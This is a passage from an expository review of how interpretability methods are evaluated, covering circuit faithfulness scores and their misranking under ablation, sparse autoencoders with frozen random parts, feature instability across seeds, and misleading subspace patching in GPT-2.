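Average scores can also hide rare but severe failures. To find them, uit de Bos and Garriga-Alonso (2024), in *Adversarial Circuit Evaluation*, combined 1,000 task sentences with 1,000 replacement sentences and calculated the KL divergence between the circuit and the model for all one million pairs. For the name task, the average was 5.15 and the maximum was 14.64. The divergence would be about as large as that maximum if the model were nearly certain of a name and the circuit gave the same name a probability of one in two million.

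In the worst case, the sentence was "Then, Tiffany and Sean went to the house. Sean gave a basketball to", and the replacements came from a sentence about three men and a drink. The model's top answer was "Tiffany", while the circuit's was "them". This test is harder than the original because the replacement sentence can differ in place and object as well as names. Uit de Bos and Garriga-Alonso consider it fair because the mechanism Wang and colleagues describe doesn't depend on the place or the object.

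The circuit did much better when only the names differed. The average divergence fell to 0.59, but the maximum was still 8.83, more than 15 standard deviations above the average. In one of the worst cases, the sentence described Jacob giving a necklace to Stephen. The model predicted "Stephen", but the circuit strongly favored "Jacob". The replacement sentence also mentioned a Jacob, so false information from the resampled activations may have contributed to this failure.

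The circuit did especially badly on sentences about a kiss or a necklace. Uit de Bos and Garriga-Alonso suggest that parts of the model outside the circuit become active when the object is romantic, but they haven't identified those parts. The circuit also did badly with some other objects and places, and the data included only eight objects. Still, Zhang and colleagues used a different method and also found that the object affects which name GPT-2 chooses.

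A circuit for another task shows that large failures aren't inevitable. In that task, GPT-2 small continues "The war lasted from the year 1741 to 17" with a later year. When the replacement sentences differed only in the last two digits of the year, the maximum divergence was 0.60, about the same as the average for the name circuit. With unrestricted replacements the maximum rose to 5.31, but the circuit and the model still had the same top answer in each of the ten worst cases.

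These searches only sampled sentences at random, so they may have missed worse ones. Random samples can still put an upper bound on how common bad cases are. Uit de Bos and Garriga-Alonso calculate that with 1,049 independent samples, the 99.5th percentile of the sample has at least a 95 percent chance of being at least as high as the true 99th percentile. One could then be reasonably confident that at least 99 percent of cases are no worse than that value, provided that new sentences come from the same templates.

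Wang and colleagues used the circuit to find sentences that cause GPT-2 to make mistakes. If GPT-2 finds the answer by excluding the repeated name, then repeating the correct name too should cause errors. They added a sentence such as "Mary had a good day" before the part where John gives Mary something. GPT-2 then rated the wrong name as more likely 23 percent of the time, up from 0.7 percent. Adding a sentence about John instead lowered the error rate to 0.4 percent, so the extra length did not cause the errors. Wang and colleagues acknowledge that someone could have found these sentences without the circuit. But the result supports their claim that GPT-2 detects the repeated name, which the 87 percent score could not establish by itself.

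## When replacement signals make the worse circuit score higher

To score a circuit, researchers replace the signals outside it, but many parts of the circuit take those signals as input. The circuit may then receive combinations of inputs that never occur in the intact network, a problem known as distribution shift. In *Are We Recovering Mechanisms?*, Geng, Zhang and colleagues (2026) compared pairs of same-sized circuits that automatic searches had found for four language-model tasks. The higher-scoring circuit reproduced the model's answers less well than the other in 18 percent of pairs under resampling and 41 percent under zero ablation.

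### Familiar values in unfamiliar combinations

Resampling uses realistic values but, as Li and Janson argue, it can combine them in ways that the network never does. Grant, Han and colleagues (2025), in *Addressing divergent representations from causal interventions on neural networks*, give a geometric example. Suppose a network's activations for one class of inputs are pairs of numbers that fill a circle of radius 1 around the origin. The points (1, 0) and (0, 1) lie on its edge. Taking the first number from (1, 0) and the second from (0, 1) gives (1, 1), which is outside the circle because it is 1.41 from the centre.

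For any convex shape (one without dents or holes), some swap provably leads outside it unless the shape is a box with sides parallel to the axes. In a box, every value of one number can occur with every value of the others. Real activations are unlikely to be like that, because components that process the same text produce related outputs.

Researchers who explain image classifiers met this problem earlier. To test which pixels matter to a classifier, they blanked out the supposedly important ones and measured how far its accuracy fell. Hooker, Erhan and colleagues (2018), in *A Benchmark for Interpretability Methods in Deep Neural Networks*, pointed out that accuracy might fall only because the classifier had never seen images with blanked-out pixels. When they replaced a random 90 percent of the pixels in photographs from ImageNet, a large labelled collection, with a constant colour, accuracy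 fell from 76.68 percent to 0.5 percent. But new classifiers trained on photographs altered in the same way reached 63.53 percent, so most of the fall came from unfamiliar images, not missing information. Their method, remove and retrain, trains new classifiers for every set of pixels it tests. They acknowledge that the retrained classifier is not the one researchers wanted to explain. This would be a bigger drawback for circuits, because a retrained network could learn a different mechanism.

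### How Geng and colleagues compared circuits

Geng and colleagues call the change in a circuit's inputs "context distortion". They studied it on 14 tasks. Earlier researchers had published circuits in trained language models for four of these tasks: the name task, Greater-Than (giving a later year for the end of a war), completing Python documentation, and completing acronyms.

The other ten tasks come from *InterpBench*, a benchmark of networks with built-in mechanisms. Gupta, Arcuschin and colleagues (2024) trained ordinary transformers to carry out Tracr-compiled programs with a specified circuit. During training, they swapped activations between inputs and adjusted the weights until the output changed as the program's would. Swapping activations outside the circuit was supposed to leave the output unchanged. The resulting weights are more like those of a normally trained network than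 Tracr's are, but researchers still know which circuit is correct.

Geng and colleagues calculated two numbers for each circuit:

F = −(average KL divergence between the model's predictions and the circuit's)

Q = share of answers on which the circuit agrees with the model

The faithfulness score, F, was measured on 100 validation prompts, with signals outside the circuit replaced by resampled values, means or zeros. Rescaling F into performance recovered wouldn't change which circuit scores higher, because the baseline is the same for every circuit for a given task and replacement type.

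Q was measured on 100 other prompts, always with resampling. Each prompt received replacements from three different prompts, so Q is based on 300 answers for the name task, Greater-Than and Python documentation, and on more for the other tasks, which have several answers per prompt. On every task except Greater-Than, a circuit has to repeat the model's mistakes as well as its correct answers to score well. On Greater-Than, Q only measures how often the circuit gives a later year, regardless of the model's answer.

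If B is the circuit with the higher Q and W is the other one, F misranks the pair when

Q(B) > Q(W) but F(W) > F(B)

Both circuits in a pair have the same number of connections (or heads, for acronyms), so W can't be worse simply because it is smaller. Ties don't count as misrankings.

### Randomly edited circuits

Geng and colleagues tested the score separately from any search method by making random changes to the known circuits. They replaced anywhere from a single connection to three quarters of the circuit with the same number of connections from elsewhere.

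F misranked 4.4 percent of the pairs of edited Greater-Than circuits with resampling and 53.4 percent with zeros, which is slightly worse than chance. In the pairs misranked with zeros, the higher-scoring circuit gave a later year about 26 percentage points less often than the other one.

Whether zeros or means did worse depended on the metric. Geng and colleagues compared the published circuit for the name task with edited versions of it. When they scored the circuits by KL divergence, F misranked 33.9 percent of the pairs when the replacement signals were means, 3.9 percent with zeros and 4.4 percent with resampling. When they scored the same circuits by logit difference, the rate was 5 percent with means and 79 percent with zeros.

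Larger edits usually lowered Q, but they didn't consistently make misranking more or less common. With means as the replacement signals, 2 of the 30 name circuits with one changed connection scored higher on F than the published circuit. So did 25 of the 30 with 5 percent of their connections changed, but none of those with half changed.

The most extreme failure was in one of the InterpBench networks. The correct circuit, which is built into the network, agrees with it on 99.9 percent of answers, while thirty circuits with three quarters of their connections changed agreed on only 11 percent on average. F was higher for all thirty than for the correct circuit when the replacement signals were zeros, but for none of them when the signals were means or resampled.

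### Circuits from automatic searches

Geng and colleagues then ran four search methods (ACDC, EAP-IG, EAP and Edge-SP) 30 times on each task. EAP is a simpler version of EAP-IG that doesn't average gradients over several steps, and Edge-SP learns which connections to keep, as Edge Pruning does. The table shows how often F misranked two circuits that the same method found for the same task.

| Circuits compared | Resampling | Means | Zeros |
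|---|---|---|---|
| EAP, language-model tasks | 15.9% | 23.1% | 44.1% |
| EAP-IG, language-model tasks | 24.4% | 46.2% | 37.6% |
| ACDC, language-model tasks | 20.6% | 25.2% | 39.9% |
| Edge-SP, language-model tasks | 13.2% | 18.8% | 42.9% |
| All four methods, language-model tasks | 18.0% | 27.6% | 41.2% |
| All four methods, InterpBench | 8.7% | 12.0% | 28.9% |

A researcher who ran one of these methods several times and kept the circuit with the highest score could therefore discard a better one, but under resampling the loss would usually be small. In half of the misranked pairs on the language-model tasks, Q differed by 0.67 points or less, which is two answers out of 300 on most of these tasks. It differed by 5 points or more in only 36 of 959 pairs. Geng and colleagues counted a pair as misranked however small the difference in Q, so some of the 18.0 percent may come from the particular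 prompts they used to measure Q. A different set of 100 prompts could easily reverse a difference of two answers.

With zero ablation, 506 of the 2,192 misranked pairs differed by at least 5 points. These errors are harder to attribute to chance, and they make zero ablation a poor way to choose between circuits on these tasks.

### Restoring the original signals

If the replacements cause misranking, putting some of the original signals back should make F higher for the better circuit. Geng and colleagues tested this on 100 misranked pairs from the searches. They chose pairs that F misranked on both the validation and test prompts, and whose circuits differed in Q by at least half a point. The average difference was 3.4 points. Half of the pairs used resampling, a quarter used means and a quarter used zeros.

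For each prompt, they recorded the signals in the intact model. They then restored the original signals for that prompt in a random subset of the components that had been receiving replacements. The circuits and all other replacements stayed the same. They tried up to ten subsets containing 80 percent of the affected components, then ten each with 40, 20, 10 and 5 percent. When a subset worked on the validation prompts, they drew the next, smaller subsets from it.

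A restoration counted as a success only if F ranked the better circuit higher on both sets of prompts. At least one subset succeeded for 96 of the 100 pairs (49 of the 50 under resampling, 23 of the 25 with means and 24 of the 25 with zeros). The smallest subsets, which typically restored 17 connections into a single component, succeeded for 60 pairs.

Geng and colleagues conclude that context distortion contributed to these misrankings. They consider the resampling cases especially informative because an activation that is natural for one prompt can still disrupt a circuit processing another. They suggest that a circuit may depend on signals that don't carry the answer but keep its parts working normally. A search only for the components that do the task could miss the sources of these signals.

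### Did the replacements cause the misrankings?

The experiment changed only the signals outside the circuits, so it shows that the ranking depends on them. It is weaker evidence that F would rank circuits correctly without the distortion.

Q also comes from circuits with resampled inputs, so when F uses zeros or means, a misranking shows only that two kinds of replacement rank the circuits differently. Geng and colleagues treat the resampling ranking as correct. The InterpBench results support this choice. The built-in circuits agree with their networks on 97 to 100 percent of answers under resampling, and agreement generally falls as random edits remove more of the correct circuit. However, these networks had already been exposed to swapped activations in training, so they may tolerate resampling unusually well.

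The standard is less convincing for some of the language-model circuits. Under resampling, the published circuit for Python documentation matches its model's answer only 34 percent of the time. Two circuits at that level would both be poor accounts of the model's behaviour, whichever scored higher.

When F also uses resampling, both measures apply the same kind of distortion, so the distortion alone can't explain why they disagree. The measures also use different prompts and count different things. Suppose the model gives the right answer a probability of 51 percent and the wrong answer 49 percent. A circuit that swaps these probabilities gets the answer wrong, but its KL divergence is only 0.0008. A circuit that gives the right answer 90 percent and the wrong answer 10 percent has a KL divergence of 0.49. Q scores the second circuit higher, even though the first is arguably closer to the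 model.

Geng and colleagues acknowledge this difference between distributions and answers. They also scored the same circuits from the searches by logit difference and by the difference in probability between correct and incorrect answers. Under resampling, these measures misranked 16.4 and 17.6 percent of the pairs on the language-model tasks, about as many as KL divergence. Across all three kinds of replacement, all three measures scored the worse circuit higher in 1,354 of 15,948 comparisons. So the problem isn't limited to KL divergence, but none of these measures counts answers as Q does. Also calculating agreement on the validation prompts under each kind of replacement would help separate the effect of the measure from that of the replacements.

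The 96 percent may not hold for misranked pairs in general, because Geng and colleagues picked the 100 cases to cover many tasks and search methods, not at random. But they required each pair to be misranked on both sets of prompts, which excluded many misrankings that might have been accidents of the validation prompts. The restorations also carried over to new prompts. All 92 pairs for which an 80 percent subset worked on the validation prompts also had a subset of that size that worked on the test prompts.

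A more serious problem is that restoring signals makes both circuits more like the intact model. If every signal were restored, both would behave exactly like it and score the same. The worse circuit's lead on F must therefore disappear eventually, and before it does, a random subset may happen to give the better circuit the higher score. If each of the ten subsets at the 80 percent level had an independent 22 percent chance of doing this, at least one would do so for 92 percent of pairs, the same share as in the experiment.

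Geng and colleagues did not run the controls that could rule this out. They could have made the same restorations for pairs that F already ranked correctly, to see how often the ranking became wrong. They could also have replaced the same signals with ones from yet another prompt, to see whether any change would have the same effect. Zhang and colleagues, a group with many of the same members, did include random additions as a control when they restored heads to the name circuit to recover GPT-2's mistakes.

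Geng and colleagues also did not measure Q again after the restorations, so the success rate only shows that F came to agree with the value Q had before them. With some original signals restored, the previously worse circuit might agree with the model more often than the other. They say that restored signals may give a circuit information it could not compute itself, and they present restoration as a diagnostic test rather than a better way to score circuits. They also note that a circuit can match the model's answers without using the model's mechanism, so even a perfect ranking by Q would not identify the right circuit.

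### When unfamiliar activations matter

Grant and colleagues measured how far three common interventions move activations from their natural range. One intervention adds the difference between two average activations, another inserts an SAE's reconstruction, and the third swaps the part of an activation that lies along learned directions. The researchers used the earth mover's distance, which is roughly the average distance points in one cloud must travel to form another. In Llama-based language models, all three interventions produced activations that were farther from natural activations than two sets of natural activations were from each other.

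This distance doesn't show whether the intervention gives a misleading result. Grant and colleagues call a change harmless if the later computation ignores it. For example, if a later layer uses only the sign of a number, changing it from 2 to 5 makes no difference, even if 5 never occurs with the rest of the activation. But the change is harmless only for claims about the final output, and it could still mislead a researcher studying a step in between.

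Other changes can produce the expected answer by an abnormal route. Grant and colleagues show this with a small network that takes in four numbers. Three units compute from them, with any negative result set to zero, and the network answers "A" if the units' total is above zero. The natural activations are:

| Class | Activation | Total |
|---|---|---|
| A | (1, 0, 1, 0) | 0.25 |
| A | (0, 1, 1, 0) | 0.5 |
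| B | (0, 0, 1, 0) | 0 |
| B | (0, 0, 1, 1) | 0 |

One of the units adds the first two numbers and subtracts the last two. It stays at zero on all four activations. To turn B into A, a researcher might add the difference between the class averages, (0.5, 0.5, 0, −0.5). This changes (0, 0, 1, 0) to (0.5, 0.5, 1, −0.5), which raises that unit's output to 0.5 and leaves the other two at zero. The network answers "A", as the researcher expected, but only because of a unit that it never uses to recognise A.

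Averages can also mislead in this network. The average of the two A activations is (0.5, 0.5, 1, 0), which gives a total of 0, so the network doesn't recognise it as an A.

Grant and colleagues reduced the distance between altered and natural activations by training the learned directions to keep it small. In small artificial classifiers, directions that produced a smaller distance also worked better on classes left out of training. They warn that a smaller distance lowers the risk of activating a hidden route but does not eliminate it.

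In *Right Answer, Wrong Mechanism*, Liu and Chen (2026) tested whether distance could identify misleading interventions. They added hidden pathways to four language models, including GPT-2 small and Qwen2.5-7B. The pathways were inactive on every test prompt, so the models behaved normally, but an intervention could activate them. Liu and Chen could then switch the pathways off to check whether a successful intervention had relied on them.

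Distance from the nearest natural activation was a poor guide to whether a successful intervention worked for the wrong reason, by relying on a hidden pathway. A useful measure should usually be larger for an intervention that relied on one than for an intervention that didn't. On a task about choosing "he" or "she", the distance was larger only 21 to 46 percent of the time, depending on the model and pathway. On a task about matching verbs to subjects, it was larger at most 62 percent of the time.

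Checking the later layers worked better. Liu and Chen limited each later neuron to its range when the model naturally gives the same answer, then measured how much of the preference for that answer disappeared. This ranked the two kinds of success correctly at least 82 percent of the time when the pathway pushed individual neurons outside their usual range. It was much less reliable on the larger models when every neuron stayed within its range and only the combination was unusual, a form that context distortion could easily take.

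In unmodified GPT-2 and Pythia models, at most 0.8 percent of successful interventions relied on neurons outside their natural range. When Liu and Chen searched Qwen2.5-7B for directions outside those the model normally uses, about 30 percent of successful interventions on the verb task did. Each of these interventions changed the activation at a single point. Scoring a circuit can involve replacing hundreds of signals at once, so the low rates in GPT-2 and Pythia don't show that circuit scores are reliable.

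Some effects do seem to survive a change of context. Kadu, Kalyanasundaram and Krishnan (2026), in *What Can Activation Patching Actually Establish?*, studied two connected heads in GPT-2's name circuit. An S-inhibition head influences a name mover, which copies the correct name to the output. They asked whether the name mover's output has the same effect on the answer when the S-inhibition head changes. This takes four measurements, because each head can have its original output or a replacement:

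change in effect = [y(a₁, b₁) − y(a₁, b₀)] − [y(a₀, b₁) − y(a₀, b₀)]

Here y is the logit difference, a is the output of the S-inhibition head, and b is the output of the name mover. The subscript 0 marks the original output and 1 marks the replacement. Patching one head at a time generally leaves out the two measurements with a₁, because the name mover recomputes its output when the earlier head changes.

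In the median run, the change was 2.62 percent of the effect's typical size. A repeat on 24 new prompts, with criteria fixed in advance, also found small changes in all eight sentence templates. Kadu and colleagues call the finding exploratory, partly because their comparison with control heads was inconclusive. Because they set the name mover's output directly, the result suggests that later parts of GPT-2 respond to that output in much the same way after the change, but it doesn't test whether the name mover would still produce the right output from altered inputs.

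## Sparse autoencoders with random parts that score almost as well

If a high score shows that an SAE has found a network's real features, an SAE that can't learn those features should score badly. *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders* (Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues, 2026) tested this by restricting parts of SAEs to random or nearly random values and training the rest. The best of these SAEs explained 79 percent of the variance in a language model's activations, compared with 85 percent for a fully trained SAE. Its features also worked about as well for editing the model's answers.

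### Recovering known features

Nobody knows the true features of a trained language model, so Korznikov and colleagues began with artificial activations. They drew 3,200 random directions in a 100-dimensional space as the true features, and made each activation by adding up about 20 of them. The SAEs also had 3,200 features, with about 20 active at a time. To check whether an SAE had found a true feature, the researchers looked for the SAE direction most similar to it, measured by cosine similarity, which is 1 for identical directions and 0 for perpendicular ones.

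In the simpler of two versions, all the true features were equally common. Three of the four SAE designs explained about 67 percent of the variance but found almost none of the features. One of them, BatchTopK, learned a direction with a cosine similarity above 0.8 to the true feature for only 3 of the 3,200 features. The fourth design, TopK, recovered 99.9 percent of the features. TopK keeps exactly 20 features active on every input, while BatchTopK fixes only the average over a batch. The researchers suggest that the stricter limit leaves less room for alternative solutions.

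In the more realistic version, the most common features appeared on about one input in 16 and the rarest on about one in 300,000. All four SAE designs explained about 71 percent of the variance, but TopK recovered 43 percent of the features and the others only 7 to 9 percent.

These artificial features occurred independently of each other, which real ones probably don't. Korznikov and colleagues also tested the four designs on SynthSAEBench, artificial data with correlated features. With 20 active features, TopK explained the most variance (90 percent) and had the highest average cosine with the true features (0.64). Matryoshka was lowest on both, with 77 percent and 0.31, and the other two designs also ranked in the same order on both measures. So variance explained can rank SAEs correctly even when its value suggests they have found more features than they have.

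### How wrong directions can rebuild an activation

In 100 dimensions, two random directions are usually almost perpendicular, with a cosine of around 0.1 in size. But among 3,200 random directions, the one closest to a given activation typically has a cosine of about 0.34. Using that direction accounts for 0.34², or 12 percent, of the activation's squared length. If each further direction accounted for 12 percent of what was left, 20 of them would account for

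1 − 0.88²⁰ = 92 percent

An SAE can't search this thoroughly because it chooses all its active features in one step, but training can adjust its directions to suit the data.

Even the true feature directions don't fit a single activation especially well. If 20 equally strong features are active, each one's direction typically has a cosine similarity of 1/√20, or about 0.22, with their sum. The best of several thousand wrong directions will often fit that activation better than most of the right ones.

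Training favours frequent features because it minimises the average error over all inputs. A feature that appears on one input in 16 affects the error about 20,000 times as often as one that appears on one in 300,000. In the version with unequal frequencies, the most common 9 percent of features account for about 59 percent of feature activity. An SAE could explain over half of the variance by learning only these features, and approximate some of the rest using wrong directions.

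Chanin and Garriga-Alonso (2025) show in *Sparse but Wrong* that correlated features can also lead an SAE to learn wrong directions. Suppose feature B is present half of the time that feature A is, both have a strength of 1, and the SAE can use only one direction. If it uses A's direction, the squared error is 1 whenever B is present, for an average of 0.5. If it uses the wrong direction, A plus half of B, it is always off by half of B, so the squared error is always 0.25, half the average for A's direction.

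Chanin and Garriga-Alonso tested this on artificial data with 50 features, about 11 of them active at a time. They compared a trained SAE with one given the true features, and let each use only five features at a time. The trained SAE had a reconstruction error of 2.73 and the correct one 4.88, so a researcher choosing between them on this measure would have rejected the correct SAE. Chanin and Garriga-Alonso think most SAEs in common use have too few active features.

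Some tests of how well SAEs separate concepts have the same problem. Chanin found that, on artificial data, one of the two SAEBench tests he advises against gave a perfect SAE a lower score than 11 of 35 trained SAEs. Another test, which predicts a concept from a few SAE features, tracked the SAEs' true quality fairly well. But on its easiest tasks, almost every trained SAE scored above 99 percent, even though their average cosine similarity with the true features ranged from 0.56 to 0.79.

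### Freezing parts of an SAE

For the tests on a real model, Korznikov and colleagues trained SAEs with 73,728 features on the residual stream of Gemma-2-2B. An SAE has an encoder, which calculates how strongly each feature is active, and a decoder, which contains the directions. They compared ordinary SAEs with three restricted versions:

- With a **frozen decoder**, the directions keep their random starting values, and the SAE learns only when to use them.
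- With a **frozen encoder**, each feature responds to a random pattern in the activations. The SAE learns the directions and how strong a response has to be to count.
- With a **soft-frozen decoder**, the directions can move, but each must keep a cosine of at least 0.8 with its starting value. It can therefore turn by up to 37 degrees.

The interpretability score measures the accuracy of written descriptions of the features, much like the score Bills and colleagues used for neurons. A language model used each description to predict which of 100 passages activated the feature, and half of them did. The best restricted SAEs scored 0.87 and the fully trained ones 0.90.

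The probing test measures how accurately a single feature can identify a concept, such as a person's profession. The causal editing test copies selected feature strengths from "Tokyo" to "Paris" to try to make the model place Paris in Japan while still answering that Parisians speak French. Its score averages success at changing the chosen fact and leaving the others unchanged. These are the results for BatchTopK SAEs with about 160 active features, averaged over three training runs.

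| SAE | Variance explained | Probing accuracy | Causal editing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fully trained | 0.85 | 0.72 | 0.72 |
| Soft-frozen decoder | 0.79 | 0.66 | 0.73 |
| Frozen decoder | 0.57 | 0.69 | 0.55 |
| Frozen encoder | 0.48 | 0.64 | 0.64 |

The paper's main comparison uses the best restricted SAE for each test, so the probing figure of 0.69 and the editing figure of 0.73 come from different SAEs. No single restricted SAE matched the fully trained SAE on every test.

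Guessing would give a probing accuracy of 0.5. Measured from that baseline, the frozen decoder kept 87 percent of the trained SAE's advantage, and the soft-frozen decoder kept 72 percent. Random directions do so well partly because, with tens of thousands of features to choose from, some will match a concept by chance.

An edit that changed nothing would score about 0.5 for causal editing, because it would fail on the chosen fact and leave all the others intact. The frozen decoder's 0.55 is therefore a poor result, while the soft-frozen decoder's 0.73 is as good as the fully trained SAE's. In a later layer of Gemma and in Llama-3-8B, the frozen versions scored almost as well as the fully trained SAEs, but even the fully trained SAEs scored only 0.51 to 0.53, barely better than changing nothing.

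None of these scores measures loss recovered, and an SAE that explains 79 percent of the variance could recover more or less than 79 percent of the loss. In their appendix, Korznikov and colleagues also measured loss and KL divergence with the SAEs in place. The frozen encoder and decoder did somewhat worse than fully trained SAEs on both. The soft-frozen decoder came close to fully trained ReLU SAEs, an older design, and sometimes did better.

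### How much a soft-frozen SAE can learn

Korznikov and colleagues argue that the soft-frozen decoder can't find arbitrary true features. They calculate that the chance of a randomly placed feature lying within 37 degrees of any starting direction is less than one in 10³¹⁵. If so, the SAE's good scores must come from effective use of nearly random directions.

But a direction can contain useful information about a feature without matching it exactly. A direction that keeps a cosine of 0.8 with its starting value can reach a cosine of 0.6 with a feature perpendicular to that start, because 0.8² + 0.6² = 1. In Gemma's 2,304 dimensions, a random direction typically has a cosine of only about 0.02 with any given feature. The soft-frozen SAE can therefore learn far more about the features than random directions would capture, and its encoder is trained as usual.

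Tests with stricter limits suggest that small movements of the directions improve reconstruction a great deal. With the directions frozen at the same kind of random start, the SAE explained 43 percent of the variance. Letting them turn by up to 18 degrees raised this to 69 percent, more than 60 percent of the improvement from training them without limits. Korznikov and colleagues instead emphasise that the probing and editing scores hardly depended on whether the limit was 18 or 37 degrees. They also found that one ordinary SAE reached most of its final reconstruction quality while its directions had barely moved.

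The completely frozen versions are cleaner null tests. They did clearly worse on reconstruction and editing, but they still show that an SAE can get a respectable probing score without learned directions. The soft-frozen results are harder to interpret, because the SAE may have scored well by learning part of what the test is supposed to detect.

Small gaps between scores can also be real. Chanin ran each SAEBench test five times on one SAE from the same layer of Gemma and calculated how far apart two single scores must be to rule out noise in the test. The threshold was 0.016 for interpretability, so a gap like that between 0.87 and 0.90 is probably not just noise. For single-feature probing it was 0.035, slightly more than the gap between the frozen decoder and the fully trained SAE. These thresholds don't account for differences between training runs.

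Across the layers and models that Korznikov and colleagues tested, fully trained SAEs explained significantly more variance than those with random parts in all 30 comparisons. They did significantly better on probing in 21 comparisons and on editing in 20. Each SAE was trained only three times, so the lack of a significant difference in the other comparisons doesn't establish that the scores are equal.

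A summary of *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders* on the model-sharing site Hugging Face concludes that SAEs do not reliably decompose networks. But the revised paper describes its findings as a critique of the tests, "not a verdict against SAEs as a paradigm".

### SAEs for untrained networks

Heap, Lawson and colleagues (2025) randomised the network instead of the SAE. In *Sparse Autoencoders Can Interpret Randomly Initialized Transformers*, they trained ordinary SAEs on transformers with random weights and got interpretability and reconstruction scores broadly similar to those for trained transformers. A later version of the paper, *Automated Interpretability Metrics Do Not Distinguish Trained and Random Transformers*, tested Pythia models of many sizes, randomised in several ways, and reported similar scores "in many settings".

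One likely reason is that text has structure of its own. Even a random network receives the same vector each time a word appears, so an SAE can find a feature for that word even though the network has learned nothing about it. Shi, Li and colleagues (2026) point out in *Feature Superposition in Neural Networks* that a good description of a feature doesn't establish that the network uses it.

Karvonen and colleagues responded by running SAEBench on SAEs for a trained and a randomly initialised copy of Pythia-1B. The SAEs for the trained copy generally scored significantly higher. The exception was the other test that Chanin advises against, which checks whether removing the features for one concept leaves other concepts intact. Classifiers for the random model started from much lower accuracy on this test, so they had less to lose. Karvonen and colleagues warn that most of their tests are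 meant for comparing SAEs on the same model.

Both results can be right, because they come from different tests and models. SAEBench as a whole can distinguish a trained network from a random one, but a high interpretability score for an SAE is weak evidence that it has found something the network learned. Loss recovered would help little with a random network, which predicts text so badly that there is hardly any performance to recover.

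### Different training runs, different features

If SAEs discover the features a network uses, two SAEs trained on the same activations should find the same ones. In a separate paper from their work on written descriptions, Paulo and Belrose trained SAEs that differed only in the seed that sets their random starting weights. According to Chanin, the SAEs shared only about 30 percent of their features. Two SAEs can therefore both reconstruct activations well but find substantially different features, and the reconstruction score doesn't identify which set, if either, is correct.

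In *Unstable Features, Reproducible Subspaces*, Gerasimov, Rusalev and colleagues (2026) looked at which features fail to reappear. They trained 96 SAEs on one layer of GPT-2 and counted a feature as present in another SAE if that SAE had a direction whose cosine similarity with the feature's direction was at least 0.7. On average, a feature reappeared about 75 percent of the time. Many features appeared in nearly every SAE, a smaller group appeared in almost none, and few were in between. The 75 percent isn't directly comparable with Paulo and Belrose's 30 percent, because Paulo and Belrose also compared the encoders.

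The unstable features contributed little to performance. Removing stable features damaged reconstruction and the model's predictions much more than removing four times as many unstable ones. The larger number roughly compensated for how rarely unstable features are active. Unstable features also tended to respond to superficial patterns. Their descriptions mentioned substrings 39 percent of the time, compared with 11 percent for stable features.

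Gerasimov and colleagues also found that the unstable features of different SAEs occupy much the same region of the activation space, even though the individual directions differ. Similarly, one person can describe every location on a map by its distance north and east, and another by its distance northeast and southeast. Both descriptions are exact, so accuracy can't determine which pair of directions is right. The shared region makes the disagreement between seeds less worrying for claims about the region as a whole, but it remains a problem for claims about a single feature.

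The amount of training data affects reconstruction and individual features differently. *Diminishing Returns of Data in Sparse Autoencoders* (Ghosh, Mathai and colleagues, 2026) compared SAEs trained on 5 to 50 million tokens with reference SAEs trained on 500 million. Loss recovered was already close to the reference. One ReLU SAE for Gemma-2-2B scored 99.3 percent after 5 million tokens and 99.5 percent after 500 million. It had well over 1,000 active features per token, which makes reconstruction easy. The zero-ablation baseline also makes differences between high scores small.

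Ghosh and colleagues paired features one to one with those of the reference SAE. They counted a feature as shared only if pairing by encoder and pairing by decoder produced the same match, with a cosine similarity above 0.7 in both cases. For BatchTopK SAEs on Gemma, 2.2 percent of features were shared after 5 million tokens and 28.9 percent after 50 million. For ReLU SAEs, the share rose from 28 to 47 percent.

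The standard is strict. After 5 million tokens, matching the BatchTopK features by encoder and by decoder already gave the same partner for 67 percent of them, but most of these pairs weren't similar enough to count. Two SAEs trained on all 500 million tokens from different seeds wouldn't match perfectly either, so 100 percent probably isn't a realistic target. Even so, the number of shared features kept rising long after loss recovered had almost stopped improving. *Timescale Separation in Sparse Dictionary Learning* describes the same pattern in a small transformer trained on arithmetic. Reconstruction stopped improving by the 20th pass through the data, while agreement between seeds kept rising for more than 1,000 passes.

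Testing how features affect a network's output can separate trained SAEs from random ones. In *Carrying Feature Ablations Across Sparse Autoencoder Seeds*, Li (2026) removed a feature from a network that processes images, measured the change in the network's output, and then did the same with the most similar feature from an SAE trained with another seed. A pair passed if the difference between the two changes was at most half the size of the first change. Depending on the network, layer and SAE size, 12 to 70 percent of pairs passed. No pairs passed when the second SAE had frozen random directions.

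The random SAEs had almost no chance of passing. Li gives a formula for how much two features' contributions differ at the layer where they are removed. The difference is within the limit only if the product of the cosine between their directions and the cosine between their patterns of activity is at least 0.87. A random direction is very unlikely to come that close to a learned one. The test therefore shows that different SAEs often learn features with the same effect, but those SAEs could still be wrong in the same way. In the example with features A and B, the mixture of A and half of B gives the lowest error, so SAEs trained from different seeds would tend to learn the same wrong direction.

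## Patching a direction the network does not normally use

An SAE can rebuild an activation using the wrong directions, and patching a wrong direction can change a network's output just as researchers predicted. In *Is This the Subspace You Are Looking for?*, Makelov, Lange and Nanda (2023) found that patching one direction in a layer of GPT-2 small removed almost half of the model's preference for the correct name, whereas replacing that layer's whole activation slightly increased it.

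### Swapping part of an activation

Ordinary patching replaces a component's whole activation. Subspace patching replaces only the part that lies along one direction, or a few, and keeps the rest. For a direction v of length 1, the new activation is

a + (v·a′ − v·a)v

where a is the activation on the current input, a′ is the activation on another input, and v·a measures how far a extends along v. Suppose the two inputs differ in one variable, such as which of two names comes first. If the patch makes the network answer as though that variable had changed, researchers say that v carries the variable.

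Researchers often find v with distributed alignment search (DAS), a method from *Finding Alignments Between Interpretable Causal Variables and Distributed Neural Representations* (2023). DAS keeps the network fixed and adjusts v until patching along it produces the desired answers as often as possible. Because DAS selects v for its effect on the output, a large effect is weaker evidence than it would be for a direction chosen on other grounds.

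A patch along v can work only if the two inputs differ along v and a change along v can affect the output. Makelov and colleagues point out that two unrelated directions can each meet one of these conditions. Their example is a network that takes in a number x and has three hidden units:

(h₁, h₂, h₃) = (x, 0, x)

output = 2h₂ + h₃

The output is always x, and h₃ seems to carry it. The direction v = (1, 1, 0)/√2 doesn't involve h₃. Patching along v from an input of 5 into an input of 1 changes the activation's projection onto v from 1/√2 to 5/√2, which adds 2 to both h₁ and h₂. The hidden units become (3, 2, 1), and the output is 2 × 2 + 1 = 5. In general, patching from x′ into x adds (x′ − x)/2 to h₂ and changes the output to x′. Patching h₃ would give the same output, even though h₂ is zero on every input without the patch and h₁ never affects the output.

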